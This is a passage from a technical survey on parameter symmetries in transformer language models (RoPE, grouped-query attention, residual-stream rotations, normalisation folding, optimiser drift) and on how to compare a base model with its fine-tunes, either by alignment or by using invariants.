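which is a rotation multiplied by a positive scale. Each pair thus keeps two free numbers. One can turn its query and key coordinates by the same extra angle, and one can multiply the query by s and divide the key by s. A head of dimension 128 has 64 pairs, so it has 128 free parameters between query and key instead of 128² = 16,384. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, describes the same remaining freedom, one rotation and one positive scale per frequency. The value and output matrices keep all 16,384, since RoPE doesn't touch them.

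This result depends on how the model implements RoPE. Some code bases pair neighbouring coordinates and others pair coordinate k with coordinate k + 64, so a transformation that assumes the wrong layout will change the function. Some models apply RoPE to only part of each query and key. Any invertible matrix can still act on the rest, so if 16 of 64 coordinates rotate, there are 16 + 48² = 2,320 free parameters. Models that normalise each query and key before taking the inner product need a separate derivation, because a general invertible matrix changes the length of a query.

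### What grouped-query attention ties together

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The shared key matrix can absorb only one S⁻ᵀ, so every query head in the group must use the same S. Likewise, the shared value matrix can absorb only one T, so every output matrix in the group must undo that same T, a restriction that Bento and Seabra state for rotations.

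Morrow uses Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads in 8 groups and a head dimension of 128, as an example. Grouping reduces each layer's query-key freedom from 64·128² = 1,048,576 parameters to 8·128² = 131,072. This figure leaves out RoPE, which the model also uses. Morrow's formula for grouping and RoPE together, the number of groups times the head dimension, gives 8·128 = 1,024 parameters. The value-output freedom is 131,072 parameters.

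Grouping also limits how heads can be reordered. Whole groups can swap places, and so can the query heads within a group, but a query head can't move to another group without its keys and values. With 8 groups of 8 query heads, this leaves (8!)⁹ orderings, about 3·10⁴¹, compared with about 10⁸⁹ for 64 heads that each have their own keys and values.

### When the list is complete for an attention layer

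Theorems rule out any further symmetry in attention, under conditions that almost all weight settings meet. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate their earlier theorem for attention without RoPE and prove a new one for attention with RoPE.

The theorem for attention without RoPE applies to two attention layers, possibly with different numbers of heads, in which every query, key, value and output matrix has full rank (equal to the head dimension) and no two heads in the same layer have the same QK product. If the two layers give the same output on every input sequence, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and applying one invertible S and one invertible T per head turns one layer into the other. The theorem also covers models that add a fixed sinusoidal position vector to each token, because this only shifts the input.

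For attention with RoPE, the rank condition is the same, but the theorem replaces each head's single QK product with a family of matrices, one for each offset n. The matrix is W_QᵀR_nW_K for n ≠ 0 and the symmetric part of W_QᵀW_K for n = 0, because the antisymmetric part has no effect when a token is compared with itself. All the matrices in a family must be nonzero, and no two heads may have the same family. Two layers with the same function then differ only by a reordering of heads, rotations and scales of the coordinate pairs, and an invertible T per head.

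The proof shows that the heads are linearly independent as functions. If two layers agree everywhere, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. Multiplying out the softmax denominators turns that output into a sum of exponentials that is zero for every input. This is only possible if the contributions cancel within each group of heads that share an attention pattern, so a head whose pattern no other head shares must contribute nothing.

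Both conditions are necessary. Two heads with the same QK product attend identically, so only the sum of their OV products matters, and it can be divided between them in any way. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to split one head into several. The rank condition excludes heads with unused dimensions, where some weights could change freely because the other matrix in the product cancels their effect. Tran and colleagues note that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn weights will practically never violate the conditions. A trained model may still come close to violating them. If two heads attend almost identically, shifting large parts of their OV products between them has very little effect on the output, but neither theorem covers this change because it does not preserve the function exactly.

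The theorems also cover grouped-query attention, because a grouped-query layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer in which each query head has its own copy of the shared key matrix. In an ordinary layer, each head can have a different S. Here the key matrices in a group must stay equal, and since they have full rank, all the heads in that group must have the same S.

These results apply to a single attention layer that can receive any sequence of vectors. Inside a transformer, the layer receives only normalised vectors from earlier layers, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model. They still use these results to build a method for matching the heads of two models.

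### Rotating the residual stream

The remaining symmetry is a rotation of the residual stream, which involves all the layers. Elhage and colleagues confirmed it numerically by rotating a whole transformer, and *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves it as a theorem. To compress a model, *SliceGPT* first rotates the stream, without changing the function, so that its least important directions fall on the last coordinates. It then deletes those coordinates, which does change the function.

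An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I. It is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and it preserves length, because ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖². Write N(x) = x/RMS(x) for RMSNorm without gains. The root mean square depends only on the length of x, so

N(Qx) = Qx/RMS(Qx) = Q·x/RMS(x) = Q·N(x).

Implementations usually add a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero. The equation remains exact, as the derivation in *GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on compressing vision transformers, shows. The rest of the proof follows a vector through the model:

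1. Multiply every embedding by Q, so that the stream starts as Qx instead of x.
2. The normalisation layer turns Qx into Q·N(x).
3. Replace each reading matrix W with WQᵀ. It then computes WQᵀQ·N(x) = W·N(x), so the queries, keys, values and neuron activations are exactly what they were before.
4. Replace each writing matrix W with QW. If the block used to add z to the stream, it now adds Qz.
5. The stream after the block is Qx + Qz = Q(x + z), so the next block starts from the same situation.
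6. After the last normalisation, the unembedding matrix U becomes UQᵀ and removes the rotation. The token scores don't change.

| Weights | After the rotation |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings and learned position embeddings, e | Qe |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V, and W_gate and W_up (or W₁) | WQᵀ |
| W_O, and W_down (or W₂) | QW |
| Biases that a block adds to the stream, b | Qb |
| Biases on queries, keys, values and neurons | unchanged |
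| Unembedding, U | UQᵀ |

The symmetries inside a block act on the other side of these matrices, so one can apply both at once. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) does this with a rotation of the stream, another rotation inside the attention block, and a reordering of the feed-forward neurons. W_Q then becomes S·W_Q·Qᵀ.

A general invertible matrix can't replace Q, because the replacement has to scale the length of every vector by the same factor, and only orthogonal matrices and their multiples do this. The multiples give another symmetry. Since N(cx) = N(x) for positive c, multiplying all embeddings, writing matrices and output biases by c, while leaving the reading matrices alone, preserves the function exactly except for the effect of the small constant under the square root. Two models could therefore have residual streams of very different sizes and still compute practically the same function.

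The derivation also requires the layout that *QuaRot* (2024), another compression paper, calls pre-norm, in which each block starts with a normalisation layer and a skip connection carries the stream past the block. Some models, including Gemma 2, also normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream. If that second normalisation has a separate gain for each coordinate, no reading matrix can absorb the gains, because the scaled output goes straight into the stream. The outputs then lie on an ellipsoid whose axes are the coordinate axes, and a general rotation would tilt it. Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs can still leave the function unchanged.

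### Folding gains and centring into the weights

The proof above doesn't cover models with a separate gain γⱼ for each coordinate, but folding solves this. The gains multiply the normalised vector just before a reading matrix does, so

W·diag(γ)·N(x) = (W·diag(γ))·N(x).

Multiplying column j of the reading matrix by the normalisation gain γⱼ and setting that gain to 1 leaves the function unchanged. One normalisation layer usually feeds several matrices, such as W_Q, W_K and W_V in every head, and all of them need the same factors. If the normalisation also adds an offset β, then Wβ moves into the reading layer's bias, which has to be created if the layer has none.

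Two models can compute the same function with different normalization gains, because doubling one gain and halving the matching column of every matrix applied to its output doesn't change the function. Folding the gains into those matrices also removes this difference. In models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, folding the last gains into the unembedding makes the two matrices different, and code that assumes they are equal will then give wrong results.

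LayerNorm's mean subtraction is the same as multiplying by M = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector of all ones and d is the width of the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues move this step into the preceding parameters by multiplying the embeddings, every writing matrix and every output bias by M, so that everything that enters the stream already has mean zero. The subtraction then changes nothing, and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm.

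This conversion removes another set of differences that don't change the function. In a LayerNorm model, adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to each column of a writing matrix has no effect, because every later normalisation subtracts it. Multiplying by M removes these additions, since M1 = 0. Similarly, once the gains are folded into the weights, each reading matrix receives a vector with mean zero, so adding a constant to all the entries of one row has no effect. The conversion by Ashkboos and colleagues leaves these constants in place, but multiplying the folded reading matrices by M on the right, before any rotation, removes them.

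### Do LayerNorm models have a rotation symmetry?

Papers seem to disagree on which orthogonal transformations of the residual stream leave a LayerNorm model's function unchanged. Theus and colleagues list LayerNorm among the layers that permit only semi-permutations, a class that extends permutations by letting several units share the role of one, but then apply arbitrary orthogonal matrices to LayerNorm models. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, permits only rotations that keep the all-ones vector in place. Tran and colleagues write that the orthogonal symmetry holds strictly only for RMSNorm, and that LayerNorm models need to be rewritten before it applies.

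These statements are compatible, because they concern different versions of the model. Start with RMSNorm and leave its gains in place. Suppose that rotating the input only rotates the output, possibly with new gains γ′. Then diag(γ′)Q = Q·diag(γ), or, entry by entry,

γ′ᵢQᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼγⱼ.

Wherever Qᵢⱼ isn't zero, γ′ᵢ must equal γⱼ. If no two gains are equal, each row of Q can have only one nonzero entry, so Q is a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and may flip their signs. If some gains are equal, Q may also mix the coordinates that share a gain.

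With LayerNorm, Q must also commute with the mean subtraction M, which happens only if Q1 = 1 or Q1 = −1, where 1 is the all-ones vector. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the restriction to centring, which singles out the all-ones direction. A signed permutation meets this condition only if all its signs are equal.

| Normalisation layer | Orthogonal matrices that pass through it |
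|---|---|
| RMSNorm with no gains, one shared gain, or folded gains | all |
| RMSNorm with a different gain for each coordinate | signed permutations |
| LayerNorm with folded gains and offsets | those with Q1 = 1 or Q1 = −1 |
| LayerNorm with a different gain for each coordinate | permutations, with or without flipping all signs |
| LayerNorm with gains, offsets and centring folded | all |

Van Nierop's result corresponds to the third row because his derivation doesn't transform the learned gains and offsets. The LayerNorm entry in Theus and colleagues' list fits the fourth row, and their rotations use the fifth.

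An RMSNorm model (second row) still has its rotation symmetry when its gains aren't folded, because the reading matrix can compensate for the gains as well as the rotation. If no gain is zero, replacing W with W·diag(γ)·Qᵀ·diag(γ)⁻¹ and keeping the old gains leaves the function unchanged, but the change to W is no longer orthogonal. An analyst who looks for the best orthogonal match between the unfolded reading matrices of two equivalent models would then find a remaining error and might report it as a real difference. Folding both models first avoids this.

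Centring is different because folding it into the weights replaces one kind of layer with another. In the converted model, the stream uses only d − 1 of its d dimensions, and an arbitrary rotation can point the unused direction anywhere. The original LayerNorm code would still delete the all-ones direction and so remove information from the rotated stream. If a parameter symmetry must change only the weights of a fixed architecture, van Nierop and Tran and colleagues are right to restrict the rotations. The restriction matters little when comparing two models, because one can convert both first, and freshly converted models have the same unused direction.

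### Why every layer needs the same rotation

The matrices S and T can differ from head to head because each head's queries, keys and values are used only within that head. The residual stream needs the same rotation in every layer because the skip connection adds its old content to the output of each block. If the old content x is rotated by Q₁ and the new output z by Q₂, their sum is Q₁x + Q₂z, which is a rotated version of x + z for all x and z only if Q₁ = Q₂. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1). A quarter turn of only the second vector makes it (−1, 0), and the sum becomes zero, which is not a rotation of (1, 1). *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, therefore describes the symmetry as one coupled rotation of all the matrices that read from or write to the stream.

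Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this restriction. They had planned to use one rotation, but wanted a separate one for each block because the stream's most important directions differed from block to block. So they inserted a matrix into every skip connection to undo the previous rotation and apply the next one. A standard transformer has no weights in its skip connections that could absorb these matrices, so the result is a different architecture that requires more computation. Van Nierop also adds such matrices and finds that they bring exactly as many new parameters as new symmetries.

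When two models have the same standard architecture, a comparison may therefore use one rotation for the whole stream. The symmetry does not allow a different rotation at each layer, and fitting one can hide real differences, such as a layer that writes a feature in a direction that later layers no longer read. Experiments are needed to determine how well a single rotation fits two trained models and whether training gives the stream preferred axes.

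### How many dimensions are free

Van Nierop counts the continuous symmetries of complete models. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, a head dimension of 64 and a residual stream of width 768, the heads contribute 2·12·12·64² = 1,179,648 dimensions. Rotations of the residual stream that leave the all-ones vector fixed contribute 767·766/2 = 293,761. The total equals 1.3% of the model's 117 million parameters.

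His figure of 201 million dimensions for the largest LLaMA model, which has 65.2 billion parameters, is too high because it leaves out RoPE. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of dimension 128, and a residual stream of width 8,192. With RoPE, the query and key matrices contribute 80·64·128 = 655,360 dimensions instead of about 84 million. The value and output matrices contribute 83,886,080. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, so after folding, all rotations of the stream count, which adds 8,192·8,191/2 = 33,550,336. The total is about 118 million, or 0.18% of the parameters.

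## Decide whether the two models need aligning

An architecture's symmetries determine how far apart two models' weights can be while the models still compute the same function. How much two particular models differ in this way depends mainly on whether they were trained from the same starting weights.

If one model is a fine-tune of the other, neuron 7 in the fine-tune started with the same weights as neuron 7 in the base, and both residual streams started in the same axes. Two models fine-tuned separately from one base also start with shared coordinates, but each may then drift in a different direction. Models trained from different random weights never shared coordinates, so subtracting their weights before aligning them gives almost no useful information.

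Most public language models are fine-tuned from other models. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025, 99.6% of the total.

### Why gradient steps don't follow the orbit

Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and moving along an orbit doesn't change the loss. The loss L depends on the weights only through the function they compute, so f(g·θ) = f(θ) implies L(g·θ) = L(θ). Take a continuous family of symmetries g_t, where g₀ changes nothing, and differentiate at t = 0:

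0 = d/dt L(g_t·θ) = ∇L(θ)·v, with v = d/dt (g_t·θ).

The vector v points along the orbit, and its inner product with the gradient is zero, so the gradient has no component along the orbit.

For example, Network A's first neuron has incoming weight u = 1 and outgoing weight a = 3. Suppose ua must equal 2 to fit the training data, and the loss is ½(ua − 2)². The gradient with respect to (u, a) is (ua − 2)·(a, u) = (3, 1). Rescaling multiplies u by eᵗ and a by e⁻ᵗ, so its direction at t = 0 is v = (u, −a) = (1, −3). The inner product of v with the gradient is 3 − 3 = 0.

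The symmetry doesn't depend on the data, so the result holds for every batch. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, point out that the noise from random batches therefore has no component along the orbit either.

They also prove that many continuous symmetries give a conserved quantity under gradient flow. If adding the same constant to every weight in a set leaves the function unchanged, the sum of those weights stays fixed. If scaling a set of weights leaves the function unchanged, their squared length stays fixed. For the rescaling of a ReLU neuron, the conserved quantity is the difference in squared lengths described earlier.

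For rotations, the theorem gives no useful constraint. A rotation moves the weights in the direction Ωθ, where Ω is antisymmetric, so the conserved quantity θ·Ωθ is zero at every weight setting. Each gradient step still has no component along the orbit, but many steps can add up to a net rotation, much as a falling cat can turn over with no angular momentum by changing its shape. The gradient argument is therefore a reason to expect little rotation after a short fine-tune, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

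Reordering neurons is a discrete change, so the derivative doesn't apply to it. For two neurons to trade places during training, each one's weights would have to move all the way to the other's starting values.

### How optimisers cause drift

Real training differs from gradient flow in several ways. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) argues that the loss can have a symmetry at every step of training that the learning dynamics lack.

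One difference is that real steps have a finite size. The difference in squared lengths (incoming minus outgoing), D, is −8 in the example. A gradient step with learning rate η changes D by η²(|g_in|² − |g_out|²), where g_in and g_out are the two parts of the gradient. With η = 0.1, the weights move from (1, 3) to (0.7, 2.9), and D becomes −7.92. With η = 0.01, D changes by only 0.0008 per step, so ten such steps change it by at most a tenth as much as the single larger step.

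Weight decay also changes D, because it shrinks both sets of weights by the same factor. Kunin and colleagues combine the two effects, with λ for the strength of the weight decay:

D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0) + η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−s)) (|g_in|² − |g_out|²) ds.

The starting imbalance fades exponentially, while finite steps keep adding new imbalance. The formula's predictions almost perfectly matched the values measured on VGG-16, an image classifier trained for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1. Weight decay doesn't rotate the weights, though, because it moves them in the direction −θ, which is perpendicular to the rotation direction Ωθ (θ·Ωθ = 0).

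Momentum adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step. Each of those gradients was perpendicular to the orbit at the point where the optimiser computed it, but the orbit's direction is slightly different at the current point. In the VGG-16 experiments, common momentum settings gave nearly the same curves as no momentum, apart from a different time scale. Only a very high setting, 0.99, made the normally conserved quantities oscillate.

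Adam and its variant AdamW cause more drift because they divide each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the full learning rate, so with a rate of 0.1 the example neuron goes from (1, 3) to (0.9, 2.9) and D becomes −7.6. This step is less than half as long as the gradient step to (0.7, 2.9), but it changes D five times as much. 20% of its squared length lies along the orbit.

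Morrow's Shakespeare runs show the same contrast in attention heads. The settings were:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.25 | none |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| AdamW | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| AdamW, rebalanced every 200 steps | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Learning rate times decay is 0.0001 in all three runs with decay, so decay shrinks their weights equally fast. Every 10 steps, Morrow measured what fraction of the update's squared length lay along the query-key orbit. A random update direction would give 1/(2H) in a layer with H heads. Plain gradient descent stayed far below that level, weight decay brought the fraction closer to it, and AdamW came closest, with some heads roughly reaching it. Under AdamW, the query weights grew relative to the key weights in some heads and shrank in others, most of all in the earliest layer.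 When Morrow repeated the run without decay at learning rates from 0.5 down to 0.0625, the drift per step decreased with the learning rate.

These models started from random weights, and fine-tuning moves weights much less than that kind of training does. AdamW changes a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so Morrow's 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 could move a weight by up to about 5. Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps at 0.00001 could move it by up to about 0.01.

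In the largest LLaMA model, the continuous symmetries make up 0.18% of the dimensions of weight space. If fine-tuning changed the weights in random directions, only about 0.18% of the squared length of the change would lie along directions that leave the function unchanged. AdamW's updates aren't random, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that most of a fine-tuning diff does not lie along those directions.

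### Weight differences within and across families

To compress stored models, Wang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of other models, entry by entry. For three of its fine-tunes, the differences formed narrow bell curves around zero. For three models from the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, whose architecture is almost identical to Llama's apart from the embedding and output layers, the differences were much larger and had less structure. Reordering neurons could alone produce differences this large, so their size doesn't show how differently the two families compute.

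The same measurements can be used to judge whether fine-tuning could have reordered neurons. Within families, Wang and colleagues found that base weights have a standard deviation between 0.015 and 0.05, and that fine-tuning changes have a standard deviation of at most 0.02. In the least favourable case, 0.015 and 0.02, and assuming independent weights, a fine-tuned neuron differs from its own original by about 0.020 per weight and from any other neuron in the base by about √(2·0.015² + 0.02²) = 0.029. With thousands of weights per neuron, random variation is very unlikely to make another neuron closer, so nearly every neuron remains closest to its own original. For two separate fine-tunes of one base, the corresponding differences are 0.028 and 0.035, which are closer together, but a matching procedure should still pair almost every neuron with its counterpart.

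Wang and colleagues also devised a test for models whose ancestry is undocumented. It counts how many bits differ, on average, between corresponding weights. Across 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, linking pairs that differed by few bits per weight produced clear clusters by family. Simulated fine-tunes with the spreads above differed from their bases by 3.5 to 6 bits per weight, while pairs from different families differed by more than 6. They chose a threshold of 4, which classified pairs as same-family or not with 93.5% accuracy. Because this threshold is near the bottom of the simulated range, the test could classify a heavily fine-tuned model as unrelated to its base.

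A simpler check compares only the signs of corresponding weights. Within a family, these signs almost always match, while about half should differ between unrelated models whose weights are spread evenly around zero.

### Testing shared coordinates with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads activations along fixed directions, so an SAE trained on a base model should fail on a fine-tune whose residual stream has rotated substantially. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and of its chat version, then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction. The base SAE gave nearly the same loss as the chat SAE, although it used more latents per token. Deleting the activations raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so the test could detect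 a bad reconstruction. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

The test excluded less than 1% of tokens, many of which marked the beginning of a text. These tokens had unusually large activations, and the SAEs reconstructed them badly. Training Mistral's base SAE on 5 million chat activations fixed this and made it about as good as an SAE trained on 800 million tokens.

The SAE trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B didn't transfer to the chat version. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights, but that doesn't establish whether the axes moved or the features changed. Fitting a rotation and trying the SAE again would help distinguish the two explanations.

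*DLM-Scope* (2026) repeated the comparison on Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions worked almost equally well in the instruction-tuned model at every tested layer except the deepest. A residual-stream rotation has to be the same in every layer, so a failure at only one layer suggests a real change there rather than a rotation.

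Many diffing methods now assume that the two models share coordinates. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies existing SAEs for Gemma 3 1B to four fine-tunes of the model and treats any change in the latents as a change in the model's representations, because the SAEs are fixed. This argument doesn't rule out a shift in the model's axes, though that risk is probably small for a direct fine-tune. *SAE on activation differences*, a preliminary study, also assumes shared coordinates when it trains an SAE on one model's activations minus the other's.

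*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that direct subtraction often works. The study covers 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained, for example, on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. It averages the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, without aligning the models. Adding this average back into the fine-tuned model made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that could see results from these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models. If a rotation had dominated the differences, they would have reflected the base model's typical activations, not baking or finance. The study cautions that such narrow fine-tunes may not represent broader training,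 such as training a chat model.

We cannot directly reuse an SAE trained on one model in an unrelated model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAEs between language models of different sizes by first fitting an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from one residual stream to the other. An affine map is more general than a parameter symmetry, so a good fit shows that the representations are similar but doesn't show that the models compute the same function.

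### Two descendants of Llama 3.1

Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, tested whether alignment helps when two models descend from one base. Llama-3.1-Instruct and Tulu3 are separate fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Nemotron-Nano is a further fine-tune of Llama-3.1-Instruct for reasoning. To give Tulu3 the reasoning skill, the researchers subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano and added the difference to Tulu3. They did this once without alignment and twice after aligning Tulu3 with Llama-3.1-Instruct, fitting the alignment to the models' activations in one case and to their weights in the other. The alignment could reorder feed-forward neurons, rotate the coordinates inside attention heads and rescale queries against keys.

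The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models in percent, with standard errors over eight runs.

| Benchmark | No alignment | Fitted to activations | Fitted to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.4 ± 0.51 | 85.8 ± 0.41 | 83.8 ± 0.21 |
| Minerva-MATH | 42.3 ± 1.00 | 43.4 ± 0.79 | 42.5 ± 0.78 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.8 ± 0.28 | 57.3 ± 0.30 | 57.5 ± 0.37 |
| AMC 2023 | 87.2 ± 1.45 | 85.6 ± 0.91 | 90.0 ± 0.67 |
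| AIME 2024 | 55.9 ± 0.56 | 56.7 ± 1.79 | 61.2 ± 1.40 |
| TheoremQA | 49.0 ± 0.45 | 50.2 ± 0.30 | 49.2 ± 0.30 |
| Average as reported | 63.3 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

The means of the six scores are 62.8, 63.2 and 64.0, slightly lower than the reported averages but in the same order. Adding the reasoning difference without alignment raised Tulu3's reported average from 29.3 to 63.3, and alignment added about one more point. The gain from the weight-based fit comes entirely from the AMC and AIME competitions. The other four scores add up to slightly less than before.

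When Horoi and colleagues fitted a reordering to the weights, the result was always the identity. They suggest that the two models hadn't diverged enough to need reordering. Used alone, rotations fitted to activations gave the largest gain, with a reported average of 64.5, compared with 63.6 for rescaling.

They don't report how far the rotations were from the identity. The weight-based fit's rotations were probably small, because none of the five scores on their other benchmarks, which test instruction following, general knowledge and similar skills, moved by more than 0.5 points. The activation-based fit changed the scores much more. It raised the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 59.7 to 80.1, and cut the score on MMLU Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, from 29.2 to 12.5.

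RoPE may be part of the reason. The method fits an unrestricted rotation to each group's queries and keys, but Llama 3.1 uses RoPE, which permits only a separate rotation within each coordinate pair. The alignment step may therefore have changed Tulu3's function before the authors added anything to it. Scores for the aligned Tulu3 on its own would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't include them.

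### A decision procedure

The evidence supports comparing a model directly with its own fine-tune by default. Two fine-tunes of one base are usually easier to compare with the base than with each other, because the base provides a common set of coordinates. In both cases, a short check can show whether it is safe to skip alignment. The check requires the two models to have the same architecture and layer widths, and their normalisation gains to be folded into the weights.

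1. **Check the ancestry.** Use the documentation if it exists. Otherwise, count how many corresponding weights differ in sign. A share near one half suggests unrelated models or a reordering.
2. **Match the neurons.** In each feed-forward layer, find the one-to-one pairing that makes the neurons' weights as similar as possible, and count how many neurons match themselves. If the order is arbitrary, the expected number is one per layer, whatever the width, because a random permutation leaves one item in place on average.
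3. **Fit a rotation.** Run both models on the same text and find the orthogonal matrix Q that best maps one residual stream onto the other. Its distance from the identity is

   r = ‖Q − I‖/√(2d) = √(1 − tr(Q)/d),

   where ‖·‖ is the root of the summed squared entries, tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the stream. The identity gives 0, and a random rotation of a wide stream gives about 1.
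4. **Test the rotation on new text.** Compare the remaining error with Q to the error with no rotation at all. If Q doesn't reduce the error clearly, use the identity.

The distance r averages over all directions, so it can hide a large rotation in a few of them. In a stream of width 4,096, a quarter turn in a single plane gives r = 0.022, the same as a turn of 1.8° in every plane. It therefore helps to list the largest rotation angles as well. The distance can also be large without any drift, because the text hardly constrains Q in directions where the activations barely vary, and Q can be far from the identity there. The new text in step 4 guards against this because errors in those directions contribute little to the result.

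| Neurons that match themselves | Fitted rotation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Near the identity, or no better on new text | Compare directly |
| Nearly all | Far from the identity and clearly better on new text | Compare with and without the rotation |
| Nearly all, except in a few layers | Near the identity | Inspect those layers and match their neurons if needed |
| About one per layer | Far from the identity | Align the models, or use a method that doesn't need shared coordinates |

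None of these studies sets a cut-off for "nearly all" or "near", so an analyst has to choose one, for example by running the same steps on two neighbouring snapshots from one training run. In borderline cases, it is safer to use the identity (no rotation) for related models, because a fitted rotation can hide part of a real change.

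## Compare the models without aligning them: invariant quantities and canonical forms

An analyst can compare two models that don't share coordinates without aligning them. One way is to compare invariants, which are quantities that a given parameter symmetry cannot change. Another is to convert each model separately to a canonical form, one agreed representative of its orbit, and subtract the results. Neither method fits a transformation between the models, so a real change can't be removed by the fit. However, invariants discard information, and a canonical form can change abruptly when the weights barely change.

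### Products of attention matrices

Without RoPE, the QK product W_QᵀW_K and the OV product W_OW_V don't depend on the coordinates inside a head, because the matrices S and T cancel. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) pairs each redundancy of an attention layer with a quantity it can't change, and uses these two products as the invariants for a head's coordinates. When one model's products are subtracted from another's, S and T don't affect the result.

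A residual-stream rotation still changes both products. It replaces W_Q with W_QQᵀ and W_K with W_KQᵀ, so the QK product G becomes QGQᵀ, and the OV product changes in the same way. In a two-dimensional stream, for example, a rotation by 45° turns

G = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] into QGQᵀ = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]].

All four entries differ, but the properties that don't depend on the axes are the same. Both matrices have singular values 2 and 1 (the factors by which they stretch their principal directions), rank 2 and trace 3. Bento proposes a signature for each head made up of the eigenvalues of the QK product, the singular values of the OV product, and the size of the commutator G_QK·G_OV − G_OV·G_QK. Rotating the basis doesn't change the commutator's size because both products rotate together.

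Both models need their normalisation gains folded into the weights first, since otherwise moving a factor from a gain into W_Q changes the product. Rescaling the whole stream by c also multiplies the OV product by c, so ratios of its singular values are safer to compare than the values themselves. The products are large, but their nonzero singular values take little computation to find. If W_Qᵀ = U₁L₁ and W_Kᵀ = U₂L₂, where U₁ and U₂ have orthonormal columns, then W_QᵀW_K = U₁(L₁L₂ᵀ)U₂ᵀ. This has the same nonzero singular values as L₁L₂ᵀ, which is only as wide as the head.

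Singular values don't contain information about directions. Suppose two heads have the same QK product, G₁ = G₂ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], and fine-tuning changes G₂ to [[1, 0], [0, 2]]. Each head still has singular values 2 and 1, but no single rotation of the stream turns both old products into the new ones, so fine-tuning did more than rotate the stream. Rotating the stream doesn't change tr(G₁ᵀG₂), but fine-tuning lowers it from 5 to 4. Comparing parts of a model with one another therefore recovers some of the information that separate singular values lose.

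Token embeddings offer another fixed reference. For tokens a and b with embeddings e_a and e_b, the number e_aᵀGe_b doesn't change under rotation, because (Qe_a)ᵀ(QGQᵀ)(Qe_b) = e_aᵀGe_b. Each number belongs to a known pair of tokens, so a change in it is easier to interpret than a change in a singular value. In deeper layers, these numbers are only a rough guide to the head's behaviour, because the residual stream there also contains what earlier layers have added.

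### The version for RoPE

With RoPE, heads with equal QK products can still attend differently, like the two in the earlier example that gave scores of 3 and 7, so the comparison has to cover W_QᵀR_nW_K at every offset n. Splitting it by coordinate pair makes this a finite task. Write a and b for the two rows of W_Q that belong to pair k, and a′ and b′ for the matching rows of W_K, all as column vectors. Then

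W_QᵀR_nW_K = Σₖ (cos(nφₖ)·Cₖ + sin(nφₖ)·Dₖ), with Cₖ = aa′ᵀ + bb′ᵀ and Dₖ = ba′ᵀ − ab′ᵀ.

Since the angles φₖ all differ, two heads match at every offset only if all their Cₖ and Dₖ match. A head of dimension 128 therefore has 128 matrices to compare, each of rank at most 2. The two heads in the example have the same C, which gives 4, but different D, which gives 3 for one head and 7 for the other. A stream rotation changes these matrices just as it changes G, but leaves their singular values unchanged.

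Bento condenses the family into one number per head. It is the average, over offsets 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, of

‖W_QᵀR_nW_K − W_QᵀW_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖².

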